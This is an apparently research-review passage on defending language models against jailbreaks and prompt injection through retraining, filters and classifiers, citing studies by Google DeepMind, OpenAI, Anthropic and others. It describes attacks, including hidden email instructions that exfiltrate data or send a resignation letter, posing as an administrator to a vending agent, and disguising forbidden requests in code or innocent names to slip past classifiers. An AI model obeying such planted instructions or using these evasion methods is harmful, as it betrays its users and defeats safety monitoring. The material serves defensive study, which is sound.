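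The attacker's methods changed as the defender improved. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the successful strategies against the original model, more than any other category, but less than 5% against the defender after one round. The most common categories were then neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions. This is the kind of non-stationary distribution Fallah and colleagues describe, since the defender's update pushed the attacker towards other methods. Those methods worked far less often, however, so one round of training still provided most of the protection despite the change.

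Results like these depend heavily on the choice of attacker. Wang and colleagues also tried a small general-purpose model as the attacker, and even after a round of training it succeeded on only 8% of goals against the original defender. A better attacker could succeed on 73%, so a developer who had only the small model would have mistakenly thought the original defender nearly safe.

The defender's average score on tests of general ability stayed at about 56%, though its score on school mathematics fell from 75% to 68% and one coding score rose from 29% to 43%. None of these tests measures needless refusal. XSTest does, but it was no longer a fair test because the defender had trained on it.

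### What Google found when it attacked again

Google DeepMind applied the same idea to a commercial model, using attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5 (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In a typical scenario, a user asks the model to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

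The team found its first successful attacks by hand. It could not keep this up because the models changed quickly and their behaviour varied from run to run, so it automated the work. Three search methods each found a few effective texts, and a language model used those as examples to write thousands more.

The team produced the right responses by putting a warning about private information in the prompt and keeping the replies in which the model ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user asked. Gemini 2.5 learned from these replies through supervised fine-tuning and also trained against attacks with reinforcement learning.

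The team then tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on the old model and 18% on the new one. Fresh searches against Gemini 2.5 gave a less comfortable picture:

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text, seeing only the target's replies | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
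| A language model rewrites the text, with a second model as critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| A program adds random fragments of text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the best text from that search worked. Finding that text took from several hundred to more than 100,000 queries. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

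The attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. But an attacker would choose the best method, which still worked 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut this to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was already down to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, which had not received the training, so the training added little protection beyond the warning in this scenario.

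The effect of the training is hard to separate from other differences between the two models. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in some ways, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow hidden ones well. They conclude that training can make attacks harder and more expensive but cannot make a model immune.

### Updating a browser agent already in use

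OpenAI has searched for new attacks and trained against them in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that people were already using. In the browser's agent mode, the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hide instructions in material the agent might read.

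Before settling on an attack, OpenAI's own attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. It gets better feedback than a criminal would, because OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders.

In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

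OpenAI then trains the agent on attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. By December 2025 it had released one retrained version to all Atlas users. It also imitates attacks seen in real use and puts them through the same process as invented ones. This is continual training in the sense used here, though each update is a new release rather than a small change after every conversation.

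The post gives no attack success rate before or after the update, so nobody outside the company could tell how much safer the browser had become. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Fortune (2025) reported the statement alongside a warning from Brave, which makes a competing browser, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks. OpenAI aimed to keep making attacks harder, as Vassilev also recommends.

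### When attacker and defender learn together

In July 2026 OpenAI published figures for a later system. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker trained through self-play, which means that the attacker and its opponents all learn during the same run. In the IH-Challenge training the attacking model was frozen, so the attack at step $t$ was $S(\theta_t)$. With self-play it becomes

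$$a_t=S_{\phi_t}(\theta_t),$$

where $\phi_t$ stands for the attacker's current weights. The student now gets better at attacking as well as facing a better tutor.

Each exercise starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from web pages. The system pauses the task when the defender is about to read something from outside and lets the attacker edit one part of it. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then resumes the task, and both models learn from the result.

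The attacker earns a reward if its hidden instruction works. The defender earns one for both resisting the instruction and finishing the task, so an agent that refuses to read any email would score badly. The CLaaS experiment had no safeguard against this kind of refusal.

In a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge tasks, Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the attacker helps. They trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test and revise its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play defender improved fastest and was the most robust in the end on separate tests. This suggests that Guo and colleagues could have trained a stronger model by updating their attacker too.

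*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit for smaller open models. Self-play improved safety by 17.33% more than training the defender alone against a static attacker. The self-play attackers also wrote more unusual messages. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 24.7 for their messages and 8.6 for those of an attacker trained on its own.

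GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's models. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of one of its main GPT-5 models. GPT-Red was no longer learning when it wrote the prompt injections used to train GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI released.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the project, says that GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often on the hardest direct prompt-injection test as the company's best model of four months earlier. It also says that needless refusals did not increase. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of the attacker's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% on GPT-5.6. The success rate varies enormously with the test:

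| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, per attempt | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's hidden instructions in new scenarios, per attempt | Below 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Below 10% | OpenAI |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Below 23% | MIT Technology Review |
| Hard attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |

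The last row best represents attacks that the developer did not anticipate. For part of that test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole collections of tasks out of training, including all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of these attacks, so the training carried over to new attacks, but its failure rate was hundreds of times the 0.05% in the first row.

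Even at these low rates, a persistent attacker could still succeed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that stronger hidden instructions succeed about 3.8% of the time and notes that many would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 18 attempts.

As with Gemini, the models differ in more than their defensive training, so the improvement from one release to the next may partly reflect those other differences. GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks and much of the test. It could revise its messages against GPT-5.6, but it was trained against earlier models. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often, as the attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiment did whenever it trained against the current defender.

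### How training can go round in circles

Two models that learn from each other may keep changing without getting better. Suppose students attack the invented tutor only by claiming to be teachers or by asking for stories. As before, training it against story requests makes teacher claims work again. The attacker returns to teacher claims, the developer trains against those, and story requests work again. Each update succeeds against the attack that prompted it, but this cycle could continue for a year without making the tutor safer.

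This happens because each side trains only against the other's latest version. The attacker in *MAGIC*, for example, dropped strategies that had stopped working. Dropping them helps it win the current round, but then nobody checks whether they work again later.

One remedy is to save earlier attackers and keep using them. Let $F(\theta,\phi_s)$ be the defender's failure rate against the attacker saved at step $s$. Instead of minimising $F(\theta,\phi_t)$, the failure rate against the newest attacker, the developer minimises the average over all of them:

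$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}F(\theta,\phi_s).$$

A tutor that forgets how to handle claims to be a teacher now scores lower immediately, because the old attacker still makes them. The developer gets a tutor similar to the jointly trained one in the earlier example.

Fictitious play means training against the whole history of an opponent's choices. In simple games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two sides' average strategies then approach an equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed for two large language models. Averaging over past attackers can also hide a rare but dangerous one, so a developer might give more weight to the attackers that currently do best.

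Saving old attackers is better than saving only their messages, because a defender can learn to recognise the wording of stored messages, while a saved attacker can write new ones in the old style for the current defender. The extra work is modest if each exercise uses one attacker drawn at random from the collection. Wang and colleagues store successful messages rather than old attackers, but they train each new defender on the accumulated set. Their final defender resisted every test attack based on six of the ten papers.

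The attacker may also settle on a few tricks. If one message works 40% of the time and another works 39%, training an attacker only to succeed as often as possible favors using the first every time. The defender then trains on many copies of one attack and learns little about the rest.

Wallace and colleagues saw this happen with a single defender, so they used a population of defenders instead. Suppose that stories work 40% of the time on one tutor and 2% on another, and that the rates are reversed for claims to be a teacher. An attacker that always tells stories will succeed 21% of the time if it meets each tutor equally often. One that first finds out which tutor it faces can choose the better trick and succeed 40% of the time, so an attacker benefits from knowing both. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which suggests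 that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness.

In the self-play runs, the attacker showed little sign of cycling through the same attacks. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender, old or new. If the attacker had only been cycling, it should have become worse against some of the old defenders.

### How well simulated attackers predict people

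An attacker that improves against saved models may still miss attacks that people would try. The IH-Challenge trials are still the best evidence that training against a simulated attacker helps against people. In those trials, paid workers' attacks succeeded far less often after such training.

GPT-Red also outperformed people at attacking GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, and people in 13%. Access to the target explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target.

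GPT-Red's higher success rate also doesn't mean that it found the attacks people would find. The comparison measures how many scenarios each side broke, not how much their methods overlapped. GPT-Red failed in 16% of the scenarios, and these figures alone can't rule out that people succeeded only in those, though that would be unlikely. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

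There is some direct evidence that simulated attackers can anticipate some human discoveries. GPT-Red found that it could fool a model with text imitating the model's own reasoning, and a team unconnected with OpenAI devised a very similar attack at around the same time. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red had found the attack before the other team wrote about it publicly, though the head start may have been short.

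Attacks developed in simulation can also work on live systems. GPT-Red practised on a copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and it also achieved its two other goals. Human attackers use similar tactics. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false trust or pressure.

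GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that develop over a conversation and at attacks hidden in images, according to MIT Technology Review. The first weakness is serious because Cisco found that several models, including GPT-5.4, did much worse in conversations than on single prompts. The training rules also let GPT-Red alter only one tool response or a limited set of files, so a defender trained against it gets no practice with someone who plants matching false information on several websites.

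GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition's dataset, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. But people wrote those attacks for older models, and in *Adaptive Adversaries*, successful messages usually failed when researchers re-sent them to a different model. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would do if they could attack GPT-5.6 directly.

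A better test would give new human attackers the same access to GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red had and record which of their successful methods GPT-Red had already found. For now, OpenAI uses both people and GPT-Red to find attacks. When people discover an attack that GPT-Red missed, the company can have GPT-Red search for variations of it, which produces a large set of training examples before most other attackers have heard of the attack.

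## Is it enough to update the filters and prompts around a model?

A developer who has examples of a new attack can use them without retraining the model. The tutor's developer could rewrite the system prompt or put a classifier in front of the model. The classifier is a smaller model that labels each message as harmless or as an attack and blocks the attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke defences of both kinds, but those filters and prompts stayed the same during the attacks. Frequent updates might have made them harder to beat.

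A classifier has its own weights, so retraining it every week is continual training of the filter and leaves the tutor unchanged. Piet and colleagues favour this arrangement because a small classifier is much cheaper to retrain than a frontier model. A classifier update is also easier to test and withdraw. A filter can only block a message or let it through, so a bad update may keep a student from getting help, but it can't make the tutor explain factoring badly. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same day's messages and look at those on which they disagree. If the new version blocks too much, the developer can restore the old one. An operator that rents a model from another company may have no choice but to update what surrounds the model, because it can't change the model's weights.

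A filter's false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks. The false-positive rate has to be very low because harmless messages far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that catches nearly all the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also block about 1,000 harmless messages a day, ten for every attack.

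### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on the human-labeled first month of a dated collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels, a method called self-training. At the end of each week, the current detector labels all the prompts that arrived, and the next detector trains on those labels as if they were correct. If $L_0$ is the first month's data with human labels, $X_s$ the prompts of week $s$ and $f_{\theta_s}$ the detector in use that week, then

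$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Train}\Big(L_0\cup\{(x,f_{\theta_s}(x)) : x\in X_s,\ s\le t\}\Big).$$

Self-training cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.1%. Retraining each week on human labels did no better.

A detector can learn from its own labels when each new attack resembles the last. Suppose it already recognises the student's story in which a wizard solves the equation. If a classmate replaces the wizard with a robot, the detector still recognises the story and labels it as an attack. The next version is trained on the robot story too, which helps it recognise a version with a pirate the following week. But if somebody hides the request in a practice sheet unlike anything in the training data, the detector labels the sheet harmless, and the next version is trained to treat such sheets as safe. An attacker could also cause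 this deliberately.

Self-training therefore depends on a good start and on frequent updates. This table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false-positive rate of 0.3%:

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Fixed detector | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
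| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With a month of labels at the start, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month's data, but with only a week of labels it achieved almost nothing. To save money, Piet and colleagues also tried keeping only the half of the prompts about which the detector was least certain, but the retrained detector did slightly worse than one that had never been retrained.

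These results are better evidence about known tricks than about new ones. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where people posted and voted on prompts that worked for any forbidden request. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they simulated it. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. The 3,000 examples contain only 76 different prompts, each repeated about 40 times with a different forbidden request, so much of the benefit of retraining probably came from recognising wording the detector had already seen.

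The data also cover only single messages from 2023. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed filter becomes outdated as common jailbreaks change, and that updates that take few resources can prevent this. But the study leaves out attackers who try to evade the detector, so it shows little about how the filter would perform against someone who tested each new version.

### Recognising an attack by what it does

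Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from the ten months of data. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that drew a harmful reply from the model, so months of updates had barely helped it detect unfamiliar types of attack.

For such cases they built a second system, active monitoring, that needs no training. It works from the effect of a prompt instead of its wording:

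1. A moderation tool checks the model's reply. If the reply is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the forbidden request from the text around it, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
3. The system puts ten other forbidden requests into that text, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
4. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system counts the text as a jailbreak.

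Counting types of harm rules out a common false alarm. Some prompts contain a long harmful story, which the model continues regardless of the request the system inserts. All ten replies contain the same type of harm, so the score is one.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. That is lower than the retrained detector's overall 99.8%, but active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, and its accuracy did not decline over the ten months. Because it has to wait for a harmful reply, it is better at discovering attacks than at stopping the first one. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add what it finds to the detector's training data.

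### A thousand variants of one example

A developer who discovers a new attack may have only one or two examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each whole class from those few examples, instead of looking for a defence that no attack can beat.

Their method begins with a step they call proliferation. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The developer then uses these variants and ordinary queries to fine-tune a guard model, which screens messages before they reach the main model.

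Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of attack against three language models. After seeing one example of each, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate on new prompts of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. On variants it had not seen, the guard cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. One attack, for example, hid requests in a Caesar cipher or number codes during training and in Morse code during the test. With the full set of generated examples, the average attack success rate over both tests was 1.3%, compared with 12% when copies of the single original replaced them.

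Another method, which needed fewer resources, had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the attack. It also did well on attacks of the same kind but lost much more of its advantage on the variants. Rules that match particular phrases are easy to update, but attackers can easily avoid them by rewording the attack.

The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more ordinary queries. Peng and colleagues point out that this result may make the method look better than it is, because the harmless training examples and test queries came from the same collection. They also chose the unseen variants in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the updated guard. They warn that an attacker who knew how the system responds might be able to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) has since investigated one such attack, which corrupts the examples the guard learns from.

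Other researchers have tried to automate the earlier step of noticing a new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a guard model with only 137 million weights that flags prompts unlike its training data, then learns from the new jailbreaks through a low-rank adapter. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that a request on a new harmful topic may be phrased like any other message, so a system that learns only from unusual prompts will never learn from it.

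### Updating while the attack is under way

All these updates take hours or days, which is too slow for a chat already in progress. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) built a defence that changes between attempts. A small language model rewrites each message before the main model reads it, and only this rewriter learns. They decided against updating the main model this quickly because of the training cost and the risk of forgetting.

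The researchers first train the rewriter to turn a disguised request back into a plain one, which the main model is more likely to refuse. They then use reinforcement learning to reward refusals of harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones. The rewriter keeps learning while in use. When the main model refuses a message, the system assumes the message is harmful, and after every five inputs it adjusts the rewriter to make refusal of similar messages more likely. This should make it harder for an attacker to succeed by slightly rewording a failed attempt.

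The danger is that an attacker who sends fifty nearly identical messages will push the rewriter in the same direction about ten times in a row. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that points the same way as recent updates and a part $g^{\perp}$ that is new, and apply

$$g'=\lambda g^{\parallel}+g^{\perp},\qquad \lambda=0.01.$$

The system keeps all of the new part and only a hundredth of the repeated part. Removing this step raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points, more than removing any other component did.

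The experiment includes the comparison that was missing from the CLaaS study. It tests the same defence after the same initial training, once frozen and once still learning, with attackers who revise their prompts against the defended model. The attackers' budgets ran from 20 attempts in one method to about 400 rounds of search in another. Averaged over the methods, the attack success rates were:

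| Main model | No rewriter | Frozen rewriter | Rewriter that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The initial training helped more than the later updates, but the updates still stopped between a third and two fifths of the attacks that got past the frozen version. This is some of the clearest evidence that continual training helps against an attacker who is adapting at the same time. However, it comes from a small rewriter, and about three in ten attacks still succeeded.

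The effect on harmless requests is harder to judge. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, used here to score how far the main model's reply departs from a good reference answer, with lower scores better. For GPT-4o mini it was 6.8 with no rewriter, 5.7 with the frozen one and 5.9 with the one that kept learning. The other two models followed the same pattern. Clearer wording apparently helped ordinary users a little, and the updates reversed a small part of that gain. But perplexity does not measure the benign compliance rate, and an average could hide a few users whom the system had begun to refuse.

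That possibility deserves a direct test because the rewriter is trained as if every refused message were harmful. If the tutor wrongly refuses a question about exam marking, the update makes it more likely to refuse the next such question. The system limits this by mixing in earlier harmless examples and keeping the rewriter close to its starting point. The rewriter also learns nothing from successful attacks, because the main model didn't refuse them.

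### What players did after a break-in

Another kind of evidence comes from people who change their own prompts after an attack. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. An attacker's text goes between the two instructions, and the attacker wins money if the model replies "access granted" and nothing else. Players can see every attack on their account and whether it worked.

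The records cover 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024, including players' tests on their own defences. Chen and colleagues grouped nearly identical attack texts into families and looked at what happened after a family first broke into an account. Owners came back within a week in only 27% of cases, but in 78% of those cases they had a changed defence in place by the end of that week. They rewrote the instructions in 91% of the changes, so this is mostly a study of updated prompts.

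| Later attacks from the family that broke in | Success against the breached player | Success against other players in the same periods |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach, before a change of defence | 52% | 25% |
| After the change | 22% | 26% |
| After a breach with no change | 55% | Not reported |

Attack success hardly changed against the other players. It should have fallen against everyone if the attacks had become less effective or the language models had improved, so these outside causes probably don't explain the drop against the breached player. After the change, that player was about as hard to break into as anyone else, which means the typical repair brought an unusually weak defence up to the ordinary level.

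The first two rows mostly describe different break-ins, because many accounts faced repeat attacks only before the change or only after it. In the 218 cases with attacks both before and after the change, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 24%. Chen and colleagues' most careful estimate uses 203 cases in which the same family also attacked other players in both periods. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more for the breached player than for the others, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 36.2 points.

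Even this doesn't prove that the new prompts caused the whole fall, because players chose whether and when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to come back. An owner may be more likely to act after a run of thefts, which would make the earlier rate look unusually high. The 55% figure after breaches with no change is a poor control, since many of those owners had stopped playing. The 203 cases also involve more popular attacks and more experienced players than usual, and five families of attack account for 45% of the weight in the estimate.

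A repair helped most against the text that had prompted it. The fall was 47.4 points for exact copies of that text and 16.5 points for attacks in the same family under a looser definition. The study doesn't report whether attackers who met a changed defence then succeeded with another family of attack, which a defender facing an adaptive attacker would most want to know.

It does show attackers learning from one another. Players who had lost money to an attack used the same text against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.03% for similar texts that were circulating but had never reached them. Texts that attackers had first received from other players made up 8.9% of the attacks studied and 23.2% of the successful ones. The phrase "non-stationary distribution" suggests this kind of accumulation, which the CLaaS experiment may have lacked. A company that updates a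 shared filter protects all its customers at once, whereas a player who repairs one account protects only that account.

### How companies update their filters

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has updated a filter in this way since April 2026. The filter is a guard model with 1.7 billion weights that screens messages to and from other companies' language models. Previously, staff found each new attack, labelled examples, retrained the guard and released it. This took 40 to 90 hours of work per threat, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, report that an automated process now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

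The process starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a failure and supplies at least 30 examples. If the attack is a new disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, a language model infers its rules and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the guard learns not to treat classical Chinese itself as harmful. If the topic is new, such as help with illegal gambling, the system generates harmful requests along with harmless ones on the same topic, for example from people who want to discourage gambling. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples.

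Before training, the system tests the current guard on the new examples to see whether it mostly blocks harmless ones or lets harmful ones through. On an unfamiliar topic, a guard tends to block nearly everything or allow nearly everything, so even a batch with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples may produce far more of one error than the other. The system adjusts the batch to correct the more common error.

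After six rounds, the guard did better on the six new threats than fixed guards of up to nine billion weights, which is unsurprising because it had just trained on those threats. Ming and colleagues also report that it kept its general ability to screen messages. These are the company's own figures. The threats include misinformation about territorial sovereignty, so some updates responded to a change in what the operator wanted to block rather than to a new attack method. Such a change is convenient to make in a filter, because the operator can add a rule without retraining every model behind it.

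An update within a day would be early compared with the 23 days that jailbreaks took, on average, to spread from forums to websites, but late compared with Tensor Trust, where 81% of the reuse of successful attacks in the first two weeks happened on the first day. The one-day figure also excludes the time it takes to notice the attack and gather 30 examples of it.

Anthropic's experience shows that training a filter on more examples does not always fix it. The company had protected its Claude models with two classifiers, one that checked the user's message and one that checked the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past them. In one, the attacker scattered a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and asked the model to put it together. In the other, the attacker told the model to call dangerous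 chemicals by innocent names, such as "food flavorings". The second classifier received only the reply, which seemed to be about food. It could not have learned to catch this reliably, because only the user's message explained what the names meant.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, though with only two weaknesses found in the new system, the difference could be chance. The new classifier took 50% more compute to run. Later versions run a light first check on all traffic and send only suspicious conversations to a second check that uses more compute. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of it, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. Testers spent more than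 1,700 hours on the final system without finding one method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme had found such methods for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Filters can also force attackers who get through to use disguises that make the model's answers worse, at least until someone finds a better disguise. When Anthropic made Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two of the disguises, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

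The first check in Anthropic's final system is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Probes take almost no compute to run, but they tie the filter to one version of the model, so an operator who uses them can't treat the two as separate. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that even a small update to a model can silently break a classifier that reads its internal representations of text, and recommends retraining such classifiers after every update.

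### Failures that a filter can't repair

A filter is most useful against text that is unwelcome wherever it appears, such as the story that students copy from the forum. Nobody needs that exact text for an honest purpose. Developers can train a filter to recognise it and many of its variants in a day, without changing the tutor's weights.

Other messages are harmless in some apps but forbidden in others. "Just give me the answer" is a reasonable request in a calculator app, but the maths tutor must not comply with it. A filter that serves many companies can't distinguish the two cases unless its input also includes each developer's instructions. To judge whether a particular hint gives too much away, it would need to be almost as good at mathematics as the tutor, and it would no longer be small and cheap to run.

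Even a filter that judged every message correctly could only block messages. The student who pleads for the answer should get a hint, but if a filter blocks her message, the model can't give her one. A filter that stops an email because of a hidden instruction also stops the assistant from summarising the rest of it. In these cases the model itself has to ignore the bad instruction and carry on with the task. Sometimes a better prompt provides most of the defence, as Shi and colleagues found when they added a warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt. But the notes on past attacks in the CLaaS prompt did not help, and if no prompt works, the developer has to change the weights.

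A blocking filter also can't help a model that already refuses too much, because it can only add refusals. Updating a filter can't undo harm that has already happened. Peng and colleagues expect rapid updates to work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs many exchanges to cause serious harm.

The case for updating filters therefore weakens the claim of Fallah and colleagues without refuting it. Where attacks are easy to recognise and a single failure does little harm, a model that developers fine-tuned once may be adequate behind a regularly updated filter. Some part of the system still has to change as attackers adapt, but it need not be the model's weights. None of these studies tested an updated filter and an updated model against the same attackers, so we don't know which would give more protection for the same money. An operator can also do both, blocking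 a new attack at the filter within a day and adding the examples to the training data for the model's next version.

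## How can a model learn new defences without losing old ones?

Training a model on a new attack can undo what it learned about old ones. In the invented example, the tutor accepted 2% of students' false claims to be teachers after its first round of training and 25% after a second round that covered only stories. Forgetting does more harm when a model faces attackers. Losing a skill that nobody asks for does little harm, but attackers have a reason to retry old tricks after every update in case one has started working again.

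Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new attacks, $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on the old ones and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One step then changes the loss on the old attacks by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

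The tutor uses the same weights to handle both tricks, so training on stories can also change how it handles teacher claims. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the tutor gets better at handling both. If they point in opposing directions, each step that improves its handling of stories makes teacher claims more likely to work. When the training data contains no teacher claims, the loss doesn't penalize this damage, and a developer who watches only the training loss will see it fall as expected.

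In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed this with a tiny language model of two million weights. They trained it to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add modulo 1,000. Training on each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, the forgetting disappeared, which shows that the model had enough capacity for all four tasks.

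### Image classifiers that meet one attack after another

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied the same problem with attacks on image classifiers. Their defender knows one attack at first and discovers others over time. For a grace period after each discovery, the defender's loss must stay below a loose limit, and after that below a stricter one. They calculate the loss from the worst known attack on each image, so a defender that has forgotten one attack can't make up for it by doing well on the rest.

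A classifier gives every possible label a raw score, called a logit. Let $h(x)$ be the logits for image $x$, and let $C_j(x)$ be the altered versions of $x$ that attack $j$ can produce. The furthest that attack $j$ can move the logits of $x$ is then

$$r_j(x)=\max_{z\in C_j(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2 .$$

If $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the expected losses under attacks 1 and 2, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger, then for a random sample of $n$ images, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

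$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

$M_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the logits change. The last term, $D=M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/2n}$, allows for sampling error, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. With $M_2=1$, $n=10{,}000$ images and $\rho=0.05$, $D$ is about 0.014.

The idea behind the theorem is that if neither attack can move the logits far from those of the original image, the loss under each attack stays close to the loss on unaltered images, so the two losses are close to each other. A model that resists the new attack will then resist the old one about as well. However, the theorem limits only the gap between the losses, and a useless classifier that gave every image the same logits would also have almost no gap.

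Dai and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary training loss and add a penalty for movement of the logits:

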